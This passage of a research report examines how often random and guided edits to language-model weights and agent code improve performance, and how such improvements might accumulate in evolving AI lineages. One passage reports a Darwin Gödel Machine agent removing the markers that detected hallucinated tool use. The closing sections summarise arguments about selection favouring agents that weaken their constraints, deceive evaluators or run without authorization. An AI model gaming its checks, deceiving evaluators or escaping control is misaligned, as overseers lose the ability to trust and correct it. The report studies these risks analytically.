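Part of the improvement was in the format of the answers. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K, the vote of 50 copies scored 86.7%. Its newly correct answers covered 19.0% of the test questions that the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format, and 12.3% that the original had got wrong. The vote missed 0.7% that the original had answered correctly. Format therefore accounts for about 60% of the newly correct answers, but this split doesn't describe the effect of a typical edit.

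In October 2026, Dufour and colleagues showed that RandOpt keeps most of its gains when only part of the weights receives noise. They first confined the noise to a single layer, which still produced much of the gain. On Countdown, noise in any single component of OLMo-3-7B's first layer recovered at least 85% of the gain.

Dufour and colleagues then left the weights unchanged and altered only the output. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, before choosing one. They drew one random number for each token in the vocabulary and added it to that token's logit, using the same numbers throughout every answer. Each set of numbers acts like a different copy of the model that is consistently more likely to choose some tokens than others. They tested these versions, kept the best 50 and took a vote among their answers. The table shows the results for OLMo-3-7B,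 along with those of a simpler method that samples 50 answers from the original model and takes the most common one.

| Task | Original | Noise in all weights | Noise in output only | Vote by the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6% | 91.7% | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| GSM8K | 87.5% | 89.8% | 91.9% | 89.4% |
| MATH-500 | 63.3% | 80.7% | 81.3% | 77.7% |
| Chemical reactions | 28.6% | 42.6% | 42.7% | 36.3% |

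Under RandOpt's original settings, adding noise to the weights and adding noise to the output gave statistically indistinguishable results in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task.

A vote among randomly changed copies of a model can improve on the original even if no single copy does. Suppose each of 50 copies has a 40% chance of answering a question correctly, and no wrong answer has more than a 10% chance. The correct answer will almost always win the vote, although each copy is usually wrong. On new Countdown questions, OLMo-3-7B's changed copies scored an average of 1.7 points above the original, while their vote scored about 25 points above it.

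Given this challenge, RandOpt's success is no longer evidence that the solution density is high. The challenge doesn't show that the density is low, because an experiment on a frozen model can't measure what share of weight edits help. Dufour and colleagues say their results don't rule out useful structure near the original weights. The retests of single copies are more direct evidence, and they suggest that the effects are small.

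On the chemistry task, a model that always names the most common type of reaction scores 31.9%. Under RandOpt's original settings, each kind of noise brought all three Qwen2.5 models to exactly that score. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's score rose from 6.3%, apparently without the model learning any chemistry.

### Why might so many random directions be harmless?

Fisher's model seems to predict that random noise in billions of weights should almost never help. The prediction changes if only a few directions matter. Suppose the score depends on just *k* independent directions, and the best point is a distance *z* away along them. Noise moves the model about σ√*k* in those directions, so Fisher's formula becomes

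1 − Φ(σ*k* / 2*z*).

With σ = 0.001 and *z* = 1, the chance of an improvement is 48% if 100 directions matter, 31% if 1,000 do, and less than one in a million if 10,000 do. The formula doesn't include the total number of weights, so a model with few important directions could have many beneficial edits, though most would be too small to measure.

Research on fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further for a particular purpose, supports the idea that only a few directions are important. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) found in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* that adjusting a small number of dimensions can work about as well as adjusting every weight. Cendra and colleagues cite a more extreme result, in which training only 13 parameters brought a Qwen2.5 model to 91% on GSM8K.

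*The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to explain why evolution strategies work on language models. An evolution strategy makes noisy copies of a model, scores them, and moves the weights toward the copies that scored well. About 30 copies per step can be enough for a model with billions of parameters, which would be surprising if every weight mattered separately. The paper argues that the score has sharp curvature in only a few dimensions, and that these dimensions account for most of the improvement. *Neural Thickets* adds that many different edits can therefore have the same useful effect, so a random edit has a fair chance of producing some of that effect.

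If the useful directions formed one small group, a search limited to that group should find good edits faster. In *Auditing Neural Thickets with Low-Rank Routes*, Lžičař tested a version of this idea with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on Countdown. Every edit was a combination of eight random directions, and some searches were limited to a few dimensions of the space those directions span. The limited searches beat the full search in two of four comparisons and lost in the other two. Lžičař concludes that the results don't support a unique core of useful directions or a more efficient search, and that they fit better with many interchangeable directions. The outcome also depended on how the search selected its winner.

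Similarly, Cendra and colleagues found that blind search limited to 64 random directions did no better than blind search across all the weights. Good edits were no more common in those directions, but limiting the search to them made a smarter search method practical.

### How does damage grow with the size of the edit?

Training brings a model to a point where its loss, a measure of its errors, is nearly flat in every direction. Close to such a point, noise raises the loss by about

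(σ²/2) × (the sum of the loss's curvature in all directions)

on average, so doubling σ causes four times the damage. Most directions are nearly flat and add little to the sum.

This rule works only for small edits. Dufour and colleagues used a linear approximation to predict which tokens OLMo-3-7B would switch to after an edit. It predicted 90% of the switches correctly at σ = 0.001, but only 47% at 0.004 and 25% at 0.006. At the larger values of σ, the network's layers interact in ways that the approximation can't capture.

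A model fails completely once its weights are moved far enough. *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes the loss around a language model as a basin, inside which models perform almost identically and outside which they lose all their abilities. The share of edits in random directions that are fatal could therefore jump from near zero to near 100% over a fairly narrow range of σ. The experiments in *Neural Thickets* used σ between 0.001 and 0.003, so their results apply to the inside of the basin.

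The effect of noise also depends on how it is scaled. Adding the same amount to every weight changes small weights proportionally more than large ones. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) describes an alternative that scales the noise to the size of each weight. The researchers use it to damage models gradually and compare the models' errors with those of people who have lost language after a brain injury.

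### Rounding and bit errors

Developers often round a model's weights to save memory, which changes every weight slightly. Suppose, for example, that the weights in a matrix lie between −0.06 and 0.06. Storing each weight in 8 bits allows 256 evenly spaced values and gives a typical rounding error of about 0.00014, while 4 bits allows only 16 values and raises the typical error to about 0.0023. The 8-bit rounding is a far smaller edit than Gan and Isola's noise, but the 4-bit rounding is more than twice as large as that noise. Practical methods reduce the error by using a separate scale for each small group of weights.

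A hardware fault that flips a single bit changes only one weight, but sometimes by an enormous amount. Many models store each weight in a 16-bit format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction. If a weight is 0.02, flipping one of the fraction bits changes it by between 0.0001 and 0.008, which is unlikely to noticeably affect a model with billions of other weights. Flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.02 into about 7 × 10³⁶, which would probably ruin every calculation that uses it. Flipping that bit has a similar effect on any ordinary weight smaller than 2. Based on the number format rather than measurements, about one random bit flip in 16, or 6%, would probably be fatal, and most of the others would be neutral.

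Flipping one of the next four exponent bits shrinks the weight almost to zero, which should also be harmless for most weights but not all. Ling and colleagues cite a 2024 report by Yu and colleagues that a few parameters can have outsized effects. In the Ling team's own experiments, changing 16 numbers that control how quickly the first layer forgets earlier text raised the small Qwen model's score on MATH-500 from 7.0% to 24.2%. Random errors will rarely hit such weights, so the average effect of random edits is a poor guide to the worst that a single edit can do.

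### When a language model edits weights

Language models can now make guided edits to weights. Ling and colleagues report that Takehi and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to improve the small Qwen model's mathematics without training it. GPT-6 traced many of the failures to one direction in two of the model's layers and removed it, changing 0.016% of the weights. The score on MATH-500 rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, a far larger gain than any random edit achieved.

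Ling and colleagues then asked the small model to edit itself. It proposed 11,580 edits, and 69% were invalid, mostly because they repeated an earlier edit or broke a rule in the instructions. The system kept 12% of the valid edits, or about 4% of all proposals. The share that helped was probably lower, because in one version of the experiment, scores on separate questions fell in more than 40% of the rounds that kept an edit.

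The best self-edited model reached 62.2% on GSM8K, but the small model's explanations showed little understanding; one read, in full, "The cost of one chair is $11." When Ling and colleagues replaced the editor with a random number generator, the best result on GSM8K was 32.8%, about the same as the 31.9% from self-editing under the same rules. On MATH-500, self-editing reached 17.3%, while random search found no improvement with the same number of attempts. They conclude that the small model's proposals were modestly better than random ones, but that this advantage did not come from an understanding of why they worked.

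### Fine-tuning as a guided edit

Fine-tuning is the usual way to make a guided edit to a model's weights. It calculates which small change to each weight would improve the model's results on some examples, makes those changes, and repeats this many times.

Gan and Isola's comparison results give a rough estimate of how often a whole training run helps. They trained six models on each of seven tasks with two standard reinforcement-learning methods, PPO and GRPO, which make rewarded answers more likely. In 72 of the 84 resulting averages (86%), the trained model scored higher than the original on its training task. Half of the 12 failures involved Llama 3.1 8B. The largest loss came when training on olympiad mathematics cut the OLMo-3 base model's score from 13.9% to 6.9%.

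Blind edits produce gains of any size much less often than that, but a training run makes hundreds of small edits in sequence and takes far more compute than one random change. Results also varied between repeated runs. The standard deviation across three runs was typically about 0.7 points, and the largest was 5.8.

Liang and colleagues observed that during training with either evolution strategies or GRPO, a model's reward often rises to a peak and then declines, even though the settings don't change. So the same editing method can produce mostly helpful steps early on and harmful ones later.

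Training a model for one skill can also damage others, including safety. Fine-tuning does this systematically because its direction isn't random, and the changes that improve one skill can lie close to those that weaken safety. A random change to the weights should almost never do much harm to safety. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) proves a version of this, in which a random direction is exponentially unlikely to overlap much with a small set of sensitive ones. In Chen and colleagues' picture, fine-tuning creates smaller basins for skills such as mathematics, coding and safety inside the large basin of basic abilities, so a model could leave one of the small basins and still write fluently.

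Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that Qwen models can improve at mathematics when trained with random rewards, which have nothing to do with whether the models' answers are correct. Gan and Isola suggest that this works because moving a large model's weights in most directions improves its scores, so even a wrong direction may be good enough. Their evidence is that 60% to 64% of edits matched or beat the original model, but evaluation noise could also produce that result.

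Ling and colleagues point to a simpler cause, at least for the small Qwen model. If a model fails mostly because it repeats itself, almost any change to its weights might help, including training on meaningless rewards. They suggest this may also explain why GPT-6 couldn't improve Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely repeats itself.

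## Do beneficial edits add up, and do they run out?

The beneficial fraction describes single edits to one parent. To keep improving, an agent has to accumulate edits, so its progress also depends on how edits affect each other and how many beneficial ones remain.

### What two good edits can do together

Suppose edits A and B each raise an agent's score from 60% to 63%. An agent with both edits could score:

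- 66%, if they fix unrelated faults and their benefits simply add up.
- 63%, if they fix the same fault. For example, both might stop the agent from overfilling the model's context, so the second has nothing left to fix.
- 58%, if they interfere. Edit A might tell the agent to answer in one word, while edit B adds a check that rejects answers without an explanation.

The epistasis between the two edits is the score with both, minus the score with each edit alone, plus the original score. It is 0, −3 and −8 points in these cases. It can also be positive, as when one edit adds a tool and the other tells the agent to use it.

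Epistasis is hard to measure in agents because the calculation combines four noisy scores. If each score has a standard error of 6.3 points, as in the earlier example with 60 tasks, the epistasis estimate has a standard error of about 13 points.

A high beneficial fraction therefore doesn't guarantee lasting progress. Suppose 10 of 100 possible edits would each raise the score by 3 points. If they fix ten separate faults, applying all of them raises it by 30 points. If they all fix the same fault, the total gain is 3 points, and the beneficial fraction drops from 10% to zero once one of them is applied.

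In a lineage, each new edit is tested with the earlier ones in place, so an edit that conflicts with them can be rejected. Such conflicts are a bigger problem for developers who find several good edits separately and then merge them.

### How many neutral edits can a program carry?

The best measurements come from ordinary software. Renzullo, Weimer and Forrest (2023), in *Evolving Software*, studied units, a program of about 1,000 lines that converts measurements. They tried every possible copy, deletion and swap of statements in the code that its tests run, and 14,726 of the 41,344 edits (35.6%) were neutral. They then applied random sets of these neutral edits, and with 190 edits at once, half of the edited programs still passed every test.

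Conflicts between neutral edits must therefore be rare. A set of 190 edits can be divided into 95 pairs with no edit in common. If each pair had a 1% chance of conflicting, at most about 38% of the sets would pass.

Unscreened edits break a program much sooner. Renzullo and colleagues cite a 2010 experiment in which 16% of single edits were neutral, but only 0.06% of sets of four were. We would expect about that rate if each edit independently had a 16% chance of being harmless, so most of the damage probably came from individual edits rather than from interactions between them.

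These results concern tolerance, not improvement. A program with 190 changes may also have lost behavior that its tests don't check.

### Do combined edits repair bugs?

The units program had a bug that made it crash on some inputs. A single neutral edit fixed the bug 0.022% of the time, while a random set of 271 neutral edits fixed it 2.2% of the time, or 100 times as often.

This increase doesn't require the edits to help each other. If one edit has a small chance *p* of fixing the bug, a set of *n* edits has a chance of about *np* of including a fix. If the chance that the set leaves the program working is e^(−*bn*), the repair rate is about

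*np* e^(−*bn*),

which is highest when *n* = 1/*b*. Since half of the sets of 190 still worked, *b* is about 0.0036. The formula then predicts a maximum rate of 2.2% at about 274 edits, almost exactly what the researchers observed. Large sets did better because each test checked many edits at once.

The size of this advantage varied. For seven bugs in C programs, sets of the best size fixed the bug 42 times as often as single edits, on average. For ten bugs in Java programs, they fixed it 7 times as often on average. For four of those ten, no set size did better than single edits.

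After finding a repair, the researchers removed the edits it didn't need. Most repairs were reduced to one or two edits, including a set of 127 that was reduced to a single edit. The researchers searched for repairs to 357 Java bugs and found programs that passed all the tests for 54. Only four of these 54 bugs needed more than one edit, and three of those four repairs were correct. One of these repairs made different changes to two similar date-formatting functions. None of the 34 other repair tools the researchers reviewed had fixed that bug.

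Edits that only work together may still add to the variety of solutions. *Neutrality and Epistasis in Program Space* (Renzullo, Weimer and colleagues, 2018), an earlier study of small C programs, found that positive interactions between edits produced only 4.6% of all repairs but 62.5% of the distinct ones. A search that tests one edit at a time would miss such repairs unless one of the edits was harmless enough to keep until the search found the other.

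### Do good weight edits combine?

Merging edits to a model's weights is simple arithmetic, because each edit is a list of numbers to add. Merging would also save compute, because RandOpt's vote among 50 noisy copies has to run 50 models for every question, while a merged model runs only once.

Simply averaging the weights of edited models mostly fails to combine the benefits of the edits. Dufour and colleagues averaged the weights of selected noisy copies of OLMo-3-7B. Averaging raised the score from 66.6% to 68.4% on Countdown but lowered it from 63.3% to 62.0% on MATH-500. A vote among copies from a search of the same size reached 74.7% on MATH-500. The mean gain from averaging across seven tasks was 0.6 points, and most of it came from the chemistry task, where the averaged model scored 31.9%, the same as always naming the most common type of reaction.

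They also merged pairs of top copies, scaling the combined edit to the size of a single one. On new Countdown questions, the merged models scored 69.8%, compared with 69.7% for the separate copies and 67.7% for the original. If the two gains had added up, the merged models should have scored about 70.5%, allowing for that scaling. The test was probably too small to detect the difference. The top copies were also barely better than random ones, so there may have been little real benefit to combine.

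*Consolidating Rewarded Perturbations for LLM Post-Training* (Zhang, Yang and Kasneci, 2026) describes CoRP, a more careful method that combines many random edits into one and performs better.

1. Make 500 noisy copies of a model and score them.
2. Average the edits behind the best copies, giving more weight to higher scores.
3. Average them again, now favoring edits that point in the same direction as the first average and change little else.
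4. Test the merged edit on questions that played no part in building it, and keep the original model unless the gain looks reliable.
5. If the edit passes, search again around the new model.

The table shows average scores for five models on five tasks.

| Method | Models run per question | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1 | 41.9% |
| Best single copy of 5,000 | 1 | 43.5% |
| CoRP | 1 | 50.0% |
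| Vote among the best 50 of 5,000 | 50 | 56.3% |

CoRP beat the best single copy in 24 of the 25 combinations of model and task, which is good evidence that some benefits of random edits can add up. About half of its total gain came from Countdown, where four of the five original models scored below 11%. On the other four tasks, it gained 4.8 points on average.

Zhang and colleagues also compared CoRP with simpler ways of merging the same edits. One followed TIES, which merges fine-tuned models by dropping the smallest weight changes and resolving cases where models change a weight in opposite directions. The table shows changes from the original model's score, in percentage points, on school mathematics (GSM8K) and a story task.

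| Method | Math, Qwen2.5-3B | Math, OLMo-3-7B | Stories, Qwen2.5-3B | Stories, OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average weighted by score | +1.2 | +1.2 | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| TIES-style merging | +0.6 | +0.4 | −0.8 | −1.7 |
| CoRP without the test on separate questions | +0.9 | +2.7 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| CoRP | +2.5 | +1.9 | +4.4 | +0.8 |

TIES probably does poorly here because it relies on patterns that training creates. When two fine-tuned models change a weight in opposite directions, they may have learned conflicting things, whereas the direction of each change in a random edit is mostly due to chance. Researchers have had more success merging fine-tuned models, and have averaged several that started from the same model without losing accuracy.

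The third row suggests that CoRP's advantage on the story task depends heavily on rejecting bad combinations, because its more careful weighting did not help there without the separate test.

Edits that fix different errors could gain the most from being combined, but they may also be the hardest to combine. Zhang and colleagues mixed two pairs of edits in different proportions. Many mixtures worked well for the pair whose edits fixed mostly the same errors. Fewer worked for the pair whose edits fixed different errors, and mixing that pair equally did worse than the best mixture. These two examples don't show how common each pattern is.

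### What do repeated rounds add?

Most of CoRP's gain came from the first merged edit, and later rounds usually added little. In the four settings in the table above, the later rounds added 2.4 points for one model on the story task, 0.2 for the other, and nothing in mathematics.

In MIT's *Iterative RandOpt*, Gan and Isola repeat RandOpt's search in a different way. They select the best noisy copies, train the original model to imitate those copies' worked answers (distillation), and then search around the trained model. After four rounds, OLMo-3-7B scored 92.9% on GSM8K. The unedited model scored 82.9% and 87.5% in other tests, so the gain was probably between 5 and 10 points.

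An evolution strategy with the same computing budget leveled off just below 89%. Four rounds are too few to show where Iterative RandOpt would level off. Distillation is also a form of fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show that the random edits themselves add up. The trained model learns from the copies' answers and may reproduce them through weight changes that differ from the random edits.

### Has a stalled search run out of improvements?

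Beneficial edits are exhausted when few of the edits a method can make would still improve the current version. A search can also stall for other reasons, which call for different remedies.

Luck in the parent's score is one reason beneficial edits can seem to have run out when they are as common as before. Most of the 11-point gain of Dufour and colleagues' best noisy copy disappeared on new questions. If a search used that copy as the next parent and kept its original score, an equally good child would appear about 9 points worse. Scoring the parent again on new questions corrects this.

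Luck in the parents' scores also complicates the evidence from the Darwin Gödel Machine, where the average effect of edits fell in later generations. In the main run, for each extra point a parent scored, its children scored only 0.65 points higher on average, so the effect of edits appeared to fall by 0.35 points. The parents were then rated on half of the tasks and the edits' effects measured on the other half, so that a parent's luck on the first half couldn't distort the result. The fall shrank to 0.15 points, with a confidence interval from a fall of 0.35 to a rise of 0.02. Luck may therefore explain more than half of the apparent decline.

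Beneficial edits can also seem to run out because the agent is close to the benchmark's maximum score. An edit that fixes a fifth of an agent's failures and breaks nothing gains 10 points if the agent scores 50%, but only 1 point if it scores 95%. If changes of less than 2 points count as neutral, the edit would count as neutral in the second case. Developers can check for this by testing the same edits on harder tasks, or by reporting the share of failures that each edit fixes.

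Limited room for improvement only partly explains CoRP's smaller gains on GSM8K. The method gained 11.3 points with a model that started at 59%, but only 0.8 to 2.5 points with three models that started at 80% or higher. The first gain equals 27% of the model's failures and the others only 4% to 12%, so the stronger models' remaining errors were probably harder to fix as well as fewer. The smallest model started at 40%, and its gain equals only 7% of its failures, so a low starting score doesn't guarantee easy improvements.

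The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent reached 50% on its benchmark, which clearly left room for improvement. The Mendel Gödel Machine later scored much higher on part of that benchmark, although *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* notes that the Mendel system used a different language model. The Darwin Gödel Machine's fixed model may have limited what edits to the scaffold could achieve. If so, beneficial scaffold edits could run out while many of the benchmark's tasks were still unsolved.

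A search can also stall because its method no longer finds good edits that are still available. Code searches often stall early, but Pelleriti and colleagues could usually match the final result just by tuning numbers in an earlier program. The evolution strategy plateaued at 89% on GSM8K, but the same model reached 92.9% with another method.

A method may be unable to make some improvements from the start. One bug that Schulte and colleagues planted was a call to the wrong function. Their edits could only rearrange existing statements, so they could repair it only if the correct call, with exactly the right inputs, already appeared elsewhere in the program. None of their edits fixed it, although a programmer could have done so by changing one line.

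The clearest sign that beneficial edits actually run out comes from prompts. In Hu and Tang's experiments, first rewrites of a one-sentence prompt helped much more often than later rewrites. The scores came from questions that weren't used for selection, so the drop can't be explained by choosing parent prompts that had scored well by luck. The editors had probably used up the easy improvements, much as the *E. coli* in Lenski's experiment did.

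## How does the beneficial fraction limit the adaptation of an AI lineage?

A lineage can adapt only as fast as beneficial edits appear and spread, even when there are still improvements to find. Population genetics has simple formulas for both steps.

### From edits to lasting improvements

Suppose *N* copies of an agent are running, each copy receives *u* edits per day on average, and a fraction *b* of edits is beneficial. The population then produces *N* × *u* × *b* beneficial edits per day, which is its mutation supply. For example, 1,000 copies with 0.1 edits per copy per day receive 100 edits a day. If *b* is 1%, one of them is beneficial.

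Most beneficial edits soon disappear by chance. Suppose an ordinary agent leaves an average of one copy per generation, and an improved agent leaves an average of 1 + *s*. (An agent that keeps running counts as its own copy.) If the number of copies follows a Poisson distribution, an improved agent with *s* = 0.05 has a 35% chance of leaving no copies in a generation.

Fisher worked on this problem in 1922. *Fisher’s historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio* explains that he could study the carriers of a new mutation separately from the rest of the population because they are so rare at first. Let *q* be the chance that an improved agent's line survives. The line dies out only if the lines of all its copies do, so

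1 − *q* = e^(−(1 + *s*)*q*).

For small *s*, the solution is about 2*s*. With *s* = 0.05 this gives 10%, and the exact answer is 9.4%. Biologists say that a mutation has "established" once it has too many carriers to vanish by chance. Beneficial edits therefore establish at a rate of about

2*Nubs* per day.

The table shows the results for 1,000 copies, 0.1 edits per copy per day and a 5% advantage.

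| Beneficial fraction | One beneficial edit arises every | One establishes about every |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 day | 10 days |
| 0.1% | 10 days | 100 days |
| 0.01% | 100 days | 1,000 days |
| One in a million | 10,000 days | 100,000 days (274 years) |

Neutral edits also spread occasionally, each with a 1 in *N* chance of ending up in every agent. If 41% of edits are neutral, as in the example of 100 edited copies, one spreads through the whole population about every 24 days. With *b* at one in a million, the agents would accumulate about 4,000 neutral edits before the first improvement became established, so their code would keep changing while they hardly adapted.

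### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes a large population of constant size, a small advantage that every descendant inherits, and edits that don't affect each other's success. It also assumes that the number of copies each agent leaves varies by chance, with a variance of 1. In *Haldane’s formula in Cannings models*, Boenkost, González Casanova and colleagues (2021) prove a more general version, in which the chance of survival is about 2*s*/*ρ*², where *ρ*² is the variance in the number of copies per agent. If a random 10% of agents leave ten copies each in every generation and the others leave none, the variance is 9, and the wait at *b* = 1% grows from 10 days to about 90.

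*Beneficial mutation-selection balance and the effect of linkage on positive selection* assumes a survival chance of *s* instead of 2*s*, which would double every wait in the last column of the table.

A growing population loses fewer beneficial edits. If ordinary agents leave 1.2 copies on average and improved ones leave 5% more, an improved agent's line survives 38% of the time. AI agents are software, so their populations can grow quickly as long as computers are available.

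Harmful edits slow adaptation because an edit that raises an agent's copying rate by 5% usually can't save its lineage if earlier edits have already cut that rate by 10%. *The Speed of Adaptation in Large Asexual Populations* therefore multiplies the rate by the share of the population without harmful mutations. Suppose a generation lasts one day, 34% of edits are harmful, and each harmful edit reduces copying by 10%. Standard theory puts the share without harmful edits at e^(−0.034/0.1), or 71%, so the 10-day wait becomes 14 days.

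### When improvements compete

The beneficial fraction, *b*, affects adaptation most when it is small. An established edit with a 5% advantage takes roughly 90 generations to spread to half of a population of 1,000 agents. If a generation lasts a day and *b* is 1%, about nine other beneficial edits establish in that time, mostly in agents that don't have the first one. If agents can't exchange edits, the lineages carrying these edits compete, and most of the improvements are lost.

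According to *The speed of evolution in large asexual populations* (2009), this competition, called clonal interference, is negligible when the number of beneficial edits per generation multiplied by the natural logarithm of *N* is far below 1. In the example, this product is 6.9 when *b* = 1%, so improvements interfere with each other. When *b* is one in a million, the product is 0.0007, so each improvement spreads long before the next one establishes.

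*Clonal Interference, Multiple Mutations, and Adaptation in Large Asexual Populations* (2008) explains that clonal interference favors larger improvements because small ones are more likely to lose to a competitor. A line with several moderate improvements can also beat a line with one large improvement, and *The Influence of Deleterious Mutations on Adaptation in Asexual Populations* cites a yeast experiment that supports this.

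Once interference is common, the speed of adaptation rises only with the logarithm of the population size, or even more slowly. A larger beneficial fraction increases the supply of beneficial edits just as a larger population does. Raising *b* from one in a million to one in 10,000 should therefore make adaptation about 100 times as fast, while raising it from 1% to 10% should have a much smaller effect. AI agents might partly avoid this limit by merging edits from different lines, if the edits don't conflict.

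### Testing edits before copying them

A developer, or an agent that edits itself, can test an edit and copy it to every agent only if it passes. Improvements are then no longer lost by chance while only a few agents carry them. The main limits on adaptation become the number of edits the developer or agent can test and the number of useless edits that pass.

Suppose each beneficial edit raises the score on 60 tasks by 5 points. With typical noise, a developer who runs each edit 12 times on these tasks detects such a gain 80% of the time, but also accepts 2.5% of useless edits. Testing 100 edits a day takes 72,000 task attempts, not counting runs of the parent. With *b* = 1%, the developer adopts a real improvement every 1.25 days instead of every 10 days. However, the developer adopts about 2.5 useless edits a day and only 0.8 real improvements, so 24% of the adopted edits are real improvements.

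Testing again removes most of the false positives. The table shows the results for a million edits over four independent rounds of testing, assuming that every edit that isn't beneficial is neutral.

| Rounds passed | Real (*b* = 1%) | False (*b* = 1%) | Real (one in a million) | False (one in a million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 8,000 | 24,750 | 0.8 | 25,000 |
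| 2 | 6,400 | 619 | 0.64 | 625 |
| 3 | 5,120 | 15 | 0.51 | 16 |
| 4 | 4,096 | 0.4 | 0.41 | 0.4 |

At *b* = 1%, two rounds of testing are enough to make 91% of the adopted edits real improvements, but at *b* = one in a million, only about half are real even after four rounds. The extra rounds add few task attempts because few edits reach them. Most of the attempts are in the first round, which takes 720 million for a million edits. At 100 edits a day, the developer would find a real improvement about every 24,000 days (67 years), compared with every 100,000 days without testing.

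Testing therefore can't make up for a very small beneficial fraction unless it also lets the developer try many more edits. It often does, because a failed edit uses up a test but doesn't result in the loss of a working agent. Small improvements are harder to find by testing, since detecting a gain of 1 point takes 295 runs per edit, compared with 12 for a larger gain. Natural selection can favor an agent with a small advantage without separate tests.

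Testing also helps less if each agent tests only its own edits and can't pass them to the others. Its improvements can still be lost by chance early on, and the test misses a fifth of them. In the example, an improvement would establish itself every 12.5 days, slightly slower than without testing. However, agents could reject most of their harmful edits and so make more edits safely.

Repeating a test removes only errors that are independent between runs, so an edit that exploits a flaw in the test can pass every round. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, one agent removed the markers used to detect hallucinated tool use.

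### Why measured fractions don't fit the formula

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an estimated 13 of 100 attempted edits raised the score by more than 5 points. Setting *b* to 13% in the example would give more than one established improvement per day, but the calculation would be meaningless.

First, a gain in score is different from an advantage in copying. Even within the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 5-point gain makes an agent 24% more likely to become a parent if it starts from a score of 50%, but 60% more likely if it starts from 20%. In other settings, the same gain might bring no extra copies at all. The formula requires the share of edits that increase copying and the size of that increase, and benchmark experiments measure neither.

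The beneficial fraction also depends on what makes the edits, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's edits came from strong language models, not from random copying errors. The beneficial fractions measured for random changes to model weights are no better as a substitute, because they include ties and evaluation noise.

Controlled tests also protect a lineage from failed edits. The Darwin Gödel Machine kept the parent when a child failed, and its developers supplied the model, the computers and the tasks. In a population that had to maintain itself, a fatal edit could destroy a working agent.

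For an AI running without authorization, fitness would mean staying in operation and being copied. None of the experiments described so far measured the beneficial fraction for such an AI. In July 2026, Rana and Singh were still calling for a reproducible way to decide when a deployed AI has become evolvable enough to need special controls.

### Could fast generations make up for rare improvements?

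In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that natural selection will shape AI even while humans build it. He relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread more than others. AI agents can meet all three without literally reproducing, for example when a company imitates a rival's successful design.

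He expects competition between companies and between countries to favor selfish agents. By "selfish" he means that they spread at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. In one of his examples, an agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it will tend to do better. Edits that weaken an agent's constraints could then count as beneficial.

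The argument requires only that *b* is above zero for such edits. Hendrycks emphasizes the number of generations and imagines AIs changing their code hundreds or thousands of times per hour. If 1,000 agents each made 1,000 edits per hour, they would produce 24 million edits a day, of which 24 would be beneficial if the beneficial fraction were one in a million.

But editing this fast leaves only 3.6 seconds per edit to find out whether it helps. That might be enough time to test a short calculation, but not to see whether an agent attracts more customers. Without testing, harmful edits would also accumulate quickly. If 20% of edits are fatal, the chance that a line survives 100 untested edits is about two in ten billion. A high editing rate can therefore make up for a low beneficial fraction only if tests are quick and relevant to what gets agents copied.

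### Self-designing AIs on a tree of programs

Selection doesn't guarantee that fitness rises. Harris starts from a standard biological result, the Price equation, which splits the change in a population's average fitness into two parts:

change in average fitness = (variance in fitness / average fitness) + average effect of mutation.

Suppose average fitness is 1 and the standard deviation of fitness is 0.1, so selection adds 0.01 to average fitness per generation. If 10% of the copies receive an edit and edits lower fitness by 0.05 on average, edits subtract 0.005 per generation and average fitness still rises. If edits lower fitness by 0.2 on average, they subtract 0.02 and average fitness falls. Whether average fitness rises therefore depends on the whole distribution of fitness effects, including the harmful edits, as well as the beneficial fraction.

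Biological models usually treat mutation as a random walk, in which small changes can be reversed. Harris replaces this with a tree, in which each program has its own probabilities of designing various successors and a lineage never returns to an earlier program. Humans allocate the computing power, but they don't control which successors a program designs.

In this model the beneficial fraction can differ for every program. A program might design successors that are better or worse editors than itself, so a measurement on today's agent may not apply to its descendants. Fitness can even fall forever, most simply when each program designs only one successor and that successor is always less fit.

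Harris proves that fitness approaches the highest reachable level if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least a fixed chance, *η*, of producing a "locked" copy. A locked copy has the same fitness as its parent and produces only exact copies of itself. Locked copies therefore preserve gains in fitness while other lines keep changing.

Both *η* and the beneficial fraction can be small, because the proof requires only that better programs are reachable, however unlikely they are. The proof doesn't establish how long the process takes, so the beneficial fraction could still determine whether an improvement takes days or centuries.

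A weaker condition, that every program has a chance *η* of producing a successor at least as fit as itself, guarantees only that the population's long-run average fitness (a geometric mean over generations) is at least *η* times the highest reachable level. With *η* = 10%, the guaranteed minimum is a tenth of that level.

AIs with high fitness also aren't necessarily useful. Harris considers a case where fitness is the sum of capability and success at deceiving human evaluators, and the two evolve independently. Under the locking conditions, both rise to their highest reachable levels. An edit that only made an agent better at deceiving its evaluators would therefore count toward *b*. He suggests basing reproduction on objective tests, which would remove the reward for deceiving human judges but could still reward agents for exploiting flaws in the tests.

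The model leaves out merging code from different lineages, communication between AIs, and editing strategies that respond to what other AIs or humans do. Any of these could change how often edits help.

### Who decides which edits are beneficial?

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich reply to Hendrycks that AI evolution differs from biological evolution. Their distinction between domestication and "going feral" corresponds to the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios. Boudry's later essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, argues that evolution makes AIs selfish only under certain selection pressures. Developers, regulators and customers currently favor obedient and helpful systems, so an edit that made an AI harder to control would usually make it less likely to be copied.

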